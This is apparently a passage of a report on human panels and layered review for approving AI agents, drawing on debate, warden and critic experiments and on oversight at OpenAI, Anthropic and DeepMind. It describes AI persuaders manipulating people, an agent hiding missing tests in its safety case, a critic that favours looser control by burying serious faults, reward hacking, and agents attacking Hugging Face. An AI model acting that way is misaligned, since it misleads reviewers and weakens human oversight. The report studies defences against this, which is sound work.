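With real people, the warden cut the persuader's success by 38 to 45 points in three of the four decisions. In the hiring decision, the reduction was only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The last column of the table shows the harm done by false alarms. In the hiring chats, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' weaknesses for steering. In one chat, the AI raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant expressed a preference, and the warden warned the participant about the AI. Panel members need to hear such doubts. The harm was less clear in the file access chats, where people who turned down a reasonable request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file.

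If one case in five is misleading, as assumed earlier, and the rates for real people carry over to a panel, then in 100 decisions the warden would prevent seven bad ones (35% of the 20 misleading cases) and cause about seven others (8.6% of the 80 honest cases). It would therefore be worth having only if giving in to a manipulative agent does more harm than turning down an honest one, which is probably true when the agent is asking for access to a company's main servers.

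The simulations suggest that a warden doesn't have to be as capable as the persuader. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the persuader's success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the persuader cut it to 10.8%. Explaining the warnings made a bigger difference than capability did. In a separate comparison, persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its warnings than when it only flagged a risk.

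However, simulated people don't always respond as real people do. When Wachowiak and colleagues compared them on the same four decisions, the simulated people were harder to manipulate, mainly over file access, and followed the warden's advice much more closely. In one simulated scenario, a researcher pressed a safety reviewer to release a model despite three unresolved test findings. This closely resembles a review panel's situation, but nobody has run it with human reviewers.

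A warden also sees only the conversation. It might notice that the agent keeps steering members away from a question, but it couldn't tell that none of the 400 tests used the right kind of server unless someone gave it the records.

### Debate in front of human judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who couldn't find an argument's flaw alone might recognize it once an opposing AI pointed it out. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth a debater's best strategy.

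Early tests of debate had mixed results, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement with AI debaters in 2024, and their human judges benefited substantially. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no consistent benefit for AI judges who had the same information as the debaters. A panel member is between a judge who can't see the evidence and one who has all of it, because they have access to the test records but no time to read them all.

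Two more recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known developments in science and technology in a set of experiments with 507 participants in total. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after participants heard from the AI.

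| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. Debate also turned right answers into wrong ones less often. Among participants with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, this happened in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

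The 16-point improvement in accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. They recruited many people with false beliefs about the topics, so the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining the judgments of several people. Discussion after the debate barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Majority votes on separate judgments were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. But single judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting.

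In another experiment, reading both sides made no clear overall difference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people question an AI that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the AI's own 75%. An exploratory analysis found that reading both sides helped on the questions the AI had got wrong. If that holds up, an opposing AI could help a panel when the agent's case is bad, even if it doesn't raise the panel's average accuracy.

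A debater can also win by manipulating the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right, and only 30% of participants could tell which side had used them. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

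Participants in Liu and colleagues' study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weak evidence that order matters, because the study used four stories and never swapped the speaking order within a story. The two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier. Still, a panel usually reads the agent's safety case before any criticism of it, and the panel could easily have half its members read the criticism first.

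People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. The first group may simply have been more careful readers. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges assess the evidence for each side before deciding. A panel could use a checklist to ask each member which test record supports each side's main claim.

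### Critique without a fixed side

A debater assigned to argue for rejection has to do so even when the agent is safe, which could lead to false rejections, while a critic only has to report what is wrong with the file. The best test of AI critics comes from scientific peer review, where reviewers also have to check long documents written by people who want approval.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a score combining the three, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and each paper's best human reviewer got 48.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, which was limited to five criticisms per paper and so could leave out its weaker ones, while human reviews averaged about nine. About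 a quarter of the criticisms from the study's AI reviewers raised issues that no human reviewer had.

The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, exaggerated minor problems and lost track of details spread across several files. Losing track of details is worrying for a safety case with 400 test records. A panel could split the records into batches and ask the critic for its five most serious findings overall, each with the exact record that supports it. At ten minutes per finding, an engineer could check all five in under an hour.

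### A devil's advocate among the members

Groups have long asked one of their members to argue against the majority. Older psychology research suggests that such assigned dissent persuades less than sincere dissent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, note that assigned dissent lacks authenticity and that the assigned dissenter risks losing the group's acceptance. An AI doesn't need the group's acceptance, but its objections may seem even less sincere.

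Lee and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and a "junior", and the seniors appeared to control part of the junior's pay. Each group held two discussions by text chat, choosing between job candidates or business partners. In one of the discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the decision was 5.31 out of 7 without the AI and 5.89 with it. Members' sense that they could speak up safely did not change significantly.

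The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved. The rise in satisfaction could even be a bad sign for a safety panel, because members who have heard an objection may feel they have been thorough even if nobody investigated it.

The same research group, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), proposes a system in *Amplifying Minority Voices* that lets an AI raise doubts someone actually holds. A member privately tells the AI about a doubt, and the AI rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. The researchers have not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. It would protect a junior engineer who is afraid to contradict a manager. But the others wouldn't know that the doubt came from someone with relevant experience, and might dismiss it as one more automatic objection.

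There may be a similar effect among AI systems. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters did better when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. An AI that thinks the coding agent is safe might therefore argue weakly for rejection. This is another reason to ask for specific faults instead of a general case against approval. If the AI says that none of the tests used the right kind of server, members can check the records whether or not the AI was sincere.

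### When both AIs make the same mistake

An opposing AI is of little use if it misses the same things as the agent. AI developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so two models may well have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or basic design, and when they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

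An obvious remedy is to take the opposing AI from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, and measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family (usually the same developer) and 0.26 for models from different families.

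| Choice of opposing AI | Its error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, halving the opposing AI's error rate helps more than changing its family. Changing families helped even less in the actual measurements, where joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. These were simple factual claims, so the figures for safety cases could be quite different, but a panel shouldn't choose a weaker critic just because it comes from another company. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this advice, finding that without further training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers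 from wrong ones.

A panel can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In one of their illustrations, two models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, so the check finds the error. In the other four, their answers are wrong but consistent, so the check misses it.

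A more serious worry is that both AIs might favour approval. A critic that preferred looser human control could report ten trivial faults and leave out the serious one, making the panel more confident than if it had no critic. The experiments offer limited reassurance. The second AI helped even though both sides of Carro and colleagues' debates were copies of the same model, and Wachowiak and colleagues' persuader and warden both came from Google. But the researchers had told each AI which role to play, and neither had any evident reason to be lenient towards the other. Using a critic from a different developer is more useful against this problem, because two companies are less likely to give their models the same hidden preference by accident.

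Adding human experts to the opposing side would help with both problems. In Kim and colleagues' study, reviews by different AI models overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, while reviews by different people overlapped on only 3%. Some of the AI overlap may come from several models finding the same real flaw. Even so, someone who already has one AI critic will probably learn more by adding a human expert than a second AI. The AI reviewers also had a poor grasp of each field's particular methods, and a specialist can supply that knowledge.

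Another reply is to reward the critic for the faults it finds. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they also trained a critic that gained whatever the solver lost, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. They also prompted the model to be misaligned, but the training rewards overcame the prompt. A preference acquired during earlier training might be harder to remove.

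Such rewards can also go wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though it sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself fully. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge. A company could instead reward it only for faults an engineer has confirmed, and penalize it for false ones.

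Planting known flaws in practice files, as suggested for human reviewers, would show how often the critic misses one. The panel needs this figure to judge how much it means when the critic finds nothing. Suppose that 30% of proposals are safe, and that the critic finds a serious fault in 80% of the unsafe ones and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the proposal is safe rises from 30% to only 68%. A member who wants to be 90% sure that a proposal is safe before approving it could rely on the critic's finding nothing only if the critic caught more than 95% of unsafe proposals.

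### Who should control the opposing AI

No experiment has tested who on a panel should run the opposing AI. The team that built the coding agent shouldn't run it, since the team could choose a weak critic or ask it easy questions. A voting member shouldn't either, because they would decide which faults the others heard about and would be arguing the case as well as judging it.

The best person to use the opposing AI is probably the one assigned to argue for rejection, ideally an outside expert without a vote. This person would know which questions to ask and could discard the AI's false alarms before they took up the panel's time. The objections would also come from a human who had checked them and could defend them, which should make them more persuasive than objections from an AI assigned to dissent.

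The person who questions the opposing AI would have a reason to leave out reassuring results, so the panel should be able to read everything they asked and everything the AI answered. Any panel member should also be able to have a question put to the AI. The chair could choose the model before the safety case arrives, based on how many planted flaws each candidate finds.

In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, the warden sent its advice privately to the one person making the decision. On a panel, the ban on private channels should also cover the opposing AI, so that its warnings go to everyone. The company should also prevent the coding agent from accessing the opposing AI, as with the panel's notes.

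The coding agent should get one short written reply to each criticism, because some will be wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver answer the critic made up for having a weaker judge, although their judge was an AI. The person arguing for rejection could check each reply against the test records before the panel votes.

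## Layers of human review at AI developers and in law

Even a panel with an opposing AI and an outside expert can be wrong, so a company may want another body to check the panel's decision. Layered oversight uses several review bodies or checks in sequence, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. The largest AI developers already review their most important decisions this way. A later layer helps only if it finds something the earlier ones missed and can act on it.

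### Who reviews OpenAI's decisions

The first layer at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group reads staff reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and doesn't have to wait for the group's advice.

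The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. According to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026), the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

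| Body | Who chooses the members | What it sees | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Staff reports on abilities and safeguards | No, it only recommends |
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Reports from management, and the full findings of at least one outside assessor | Yes |
| Foundation board | The board itself | Reports from management and its committees | Yes, and it can replace the company's directors |
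| Company board | The Foundation | Reports from management | Yes |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI picks the organizations and can vet their staff | The models, records and people OpenAI agrees to | No, but they can publish |

The two boards and the committee can vote, though outsiders don't normally learn who voted which way. The assessors have no vote.

In theory, the committee is the strongest safeguard, but its members are part-time and depend on other people for their information. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the California agreement, cites a coalition of campaigners who doubt that a few part-time directors can do this job.

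There is also a dispute about the staff who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all of the risks. The arrangement OpenAI describes has a different weakness, because a mistake in one department can mislead both the advisory group and the committee if that department prepares the reports for both.

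### Two boards with mostly the same members

*OpenAI Report Card* says that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It describes this as a conflict of interest, because the same people must put the Foundation's charitable mission first while also seeking a higher value for investors. It also criticizes OpenAI for signing deals with companies in which its directors own shares, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras.

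OpenAI says the Foundation remains in control because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The restructuring terms also require those directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. That restriction is meaningful, but outsiders can't easily check what directors considered, although they can check who sits on which board.

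The two boards hardly count as separate layers because their memberships overlap. If each of the nine shared directors votes the same way on both boards, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can change the result only when the nine split five to four. Those two have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee, where both serve.

The two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback while at OpenAI and left in 2021. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met a requirement to add a second Foundation-only director, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment looks like a public relations move because it came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

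In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and so will probably be one of the committee's stricter members. As in the economic models, a strict member can force better evidence only if the voting rule makes that member's vote necessary. If the committee decides by simple majority, the others can approve a release without Christiano's vote.

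### What outside assessors may see and publish

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

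OpenAI argues that the programme gives the public a clearer view of how the company manages risk. An assessor working on site can use unreleased models, training data and internal documents that the company would not send to an outside laboratory. OpenAI can also fix problems before attackers hear about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to do this before assessors publish.

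The assessment protocol covers conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The assessors' announcements explain how some of these rules work in practice.

**Conflicts and cooling-off periods.** Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and the protocol provides for cooling-off periods. These generally require someone to wait between working for a company and judging it, in either order. They make sense here because people often move between these organizations, and an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid offending it.

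Money can create a similar problem, as it did with Gujarat's auditors. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. A year earlier, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors but never made payment depend on the results.

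An evaluator's conflict of interest is harder to manage when it comes from a possible takeover than when it comes from a fee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz reasonably takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. But a future offer would still be worth far more than any assessment contract, so Goodfire should probably not be the only evaluator of OpenAI on any important question.

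OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. If Transluce objects, it can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

This may be the most useful part of the arrangement. It gives the committee information that did not come from OpenAI's managers, and it lets Transluce appeal to people who can halt a release. But the same committee oversees the company's safety decisions, so it may be reluctant to hear that it approved something it should have blocked.

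In 2025, OpenAI's sample contract required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both organizations can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and these may include the most capable ones.

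Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from having an employee's casual mistake reported as fact. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true but embarrassing, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused.

### Why critics want more access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its pilot does not offer this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance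 contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

These limits matter because colleagues often know about problems that nobody has put in a report. An engineer might mention over lunch that the coding agent had failed an early test on the right kind of server. That engineer is less likely to say so if the company will learn about the conversation first.

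OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it much weaker than Altman's promise.

One of the assessors, Apollo Research, is also dissatisfied because it considers the limits on its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months on training, testing and internal use. By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

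OpenAI can choose which training run the assessors examine, so it can influence their conclusion without falsifying anything, like the prosecutor in the economic models. METR is partly protected because it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run it is given. A better rule would let an assessor choose the run too, perhaps at random from a list of all recent runs.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI could address this without giving assessors a veto. For example, it could agree to automatically refer any release with an unresolved serious finding to the Safety and Security Committee, which would have to vote on the release and give written reasons.

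### Three dismissals in October

A month before announcing the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council.

In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to the press and say they never knowingly went beyond their roles when dealing with outsiders. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies when Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and accidentally opened a sensitive message, but reported this within minutes. Balesni had worked on safety commitments between companies, with the understanding that senior staff supported the work.

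Their account is contested, and they don't claim that OpenAI dismissed them for making a safety complaint. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and the company has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. The three mainly argue that employees can no longer tell which contacts with outside safety organizations are acceptable. They asked OpenAI to publish clear rules, keep its promise on embedded auditors, and avoid making its models harder to monitor.

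Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence of the danger of self-policing. That claim is hard to judge without knowing exactly what each employee did. But enforcing even a reasonable rule can damage a company's own oversight if its staff can't tell what the rule is. Both the committee and the assessors depend on employees to point out what the official reports omit, so both layers lose that information if engineers become afraid to talk.

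One fear expressed in the letter has not come true, since OpenAI included METR in the November programme. The fear that assessors would get narrower access than promised was more justified.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, broader, employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

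It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. The partnership may be small compared with the rest of Accenture's business, but readers would need to know its size to judge whether Accenture meets this condition.

METR published its first results from this arrangement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outside layer of review can therefore add to a developer's assessment even when it broadly agrees with it.

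The public still has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion from it.

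Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has traditionally left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They don't decide on individual releases, but they can elect a majority of the directors, who oversee the people who do. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the Trust is not made up mostly of the company's own directors.

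Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives an internal body the power to block a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. If a model reaches a critical level of a dangerous capability, Google can release it only after a governance body judges the safety case adequate. An earlier version of the framework named several bodies that might do this, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but the framework has no voting rule. These bodies are also part of the company that wants to release the model, so the veto depends on their members' willingness to displease their employer.

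### Two confirmations in EU law, an audit in Illinois

Developers can still change most of these arrangements, but laws can make some layers compulsory. The European Union's AI Act has a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

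The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

Two separate confirmations protect against carelessness and against one person pressuring the other, but they protect less well against a misleading match. If the system confuses two people who look alike, both reviewers may see the same pair of photographs and make the same mistake. The Act's preamble lets both reviewers work for the same organization, and one of them can be the person operating the system.

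*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives reasons to doubt that adding a person is enough. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists judged 50 mammograms with advice from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong. When a second person reviews a facial recognition match, an organization could reduce this problem by hiding the system's confidence score from that reviewer, or by asking them to pick the person out of several similar photographs.

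The EU rule's requirement that reviewers have "authority" is also important. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Under the EU rule, either reviewer can stop a match from being used by declining to confirm it.

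Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The law is the first in any American state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will be mandatory, unlike the embedded assessments, which companies agree to voluntarily.

The value of these audits will depend partly on who selects and pays the auditors, and partly on what they check, because a company can perfectly follow a safety policy that is too weak. A yearly audit will come too late to stop most releases. Still, reviewers who know that an auditor may later reread their files may be more careful, as departing audit partners in China seem to be.

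### When another layer helps

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have correlation *ρ*, the formula used earlier for pairs of AI models gives

0.01 + 0.09*ρ*

If two review layers each miss 10% of problems, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 1% to 3.7%. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 10%, and the second layer catches nothing that the first missed.

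More layers don't necessarily solve this. Suppose each layer still misses 10% of serious faults overall, and 5% of serious faults can't be detected from the file that every layer reads, like the missing server tests in the coding agent's safety case. Every layer will miss that 5%, so adding layers can't bring the combined miss rate below 5%, even if the layers make independent mistakes on the visible faults.

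| Number of layers | Faults missed if all errors are independent | Faults missed if all layers read the same file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

When all the layers review the same file, the third and fourth are almost useless. A much less careful reviewer with separate evidence would help far more. For example, if a company has two layers that read the same file and adds a tester who misses 30% of all faults, independently of the file, the share of faults that all reviewers miss falls from 5.3% to 1.6%.

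At OpenAI, the advisory group and the Safety and Security Committee both rely on reports from company staff, and the boards share most of their members. The outside assessors are the most like the independent tester in the example, because they can run some tests of their own. But they work on models and records that OpenAI has agreed to show them, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated with the company's.

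The assessors may also share assumptions with each other and with the people they report to. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic and grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field, and ties to competing developers may partly cancel out, as they seemed to on drug committees. But people with similar training could all miss the same kind of failure, so some assessors should come from other fields, such as fraud investigation or industrial safety.

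If OpenAI's staff, its committee and an assessor all used the same AI model to summarize thousands of test records, the summaries could leave out the same detail for all three. This would be hard to detect from outside, because outsiders can't tell how much of what the committee reads was drafted by AI. Every report should state which parts an AI wrote and which records a person read. At least one layer of reviewers should also read a random sample of the original records without AI help.

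A layer also has to be able to change the decision. If the company acts on only half of what the independent tester finds, the share of faults that get through rises from 1.6% to 3.4%. Giving every layer a veto would prevent that, but like a unanimity rule, it would block more safe proposals. If four layers each wrongly reject 10% of safe proposals independently, 34% would be blocked. It would be better for a serious fault reported by any layer to trigger a vote by one body with the power to block the proposal.

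Adding a layer of review can do harm if reviewers relax because someone else will check. Suppose a lone reviewer misses 10% of faults, but two reviewers who rely on each other miss 35% each. Even if their errors are independent, both will miss about 12% of faults, more than the lone reviewer would. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar concern in 2004 about adding guards at nuclear sites.

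A company could also use planted flaws to measure these effects if it records which layers miss each flaw. Suppose it plants 200 flaws and two layers each miss 20. If their errors were independent, one would expect about two flaws to get past both layers. If ten do, the correlation between their errors is about 0.44, and the second layer catches only half of the flaws the first misses, instead of 90%. The company would then know that it needs to give the second layer different evidence, which would probably help more than adding a third layer.
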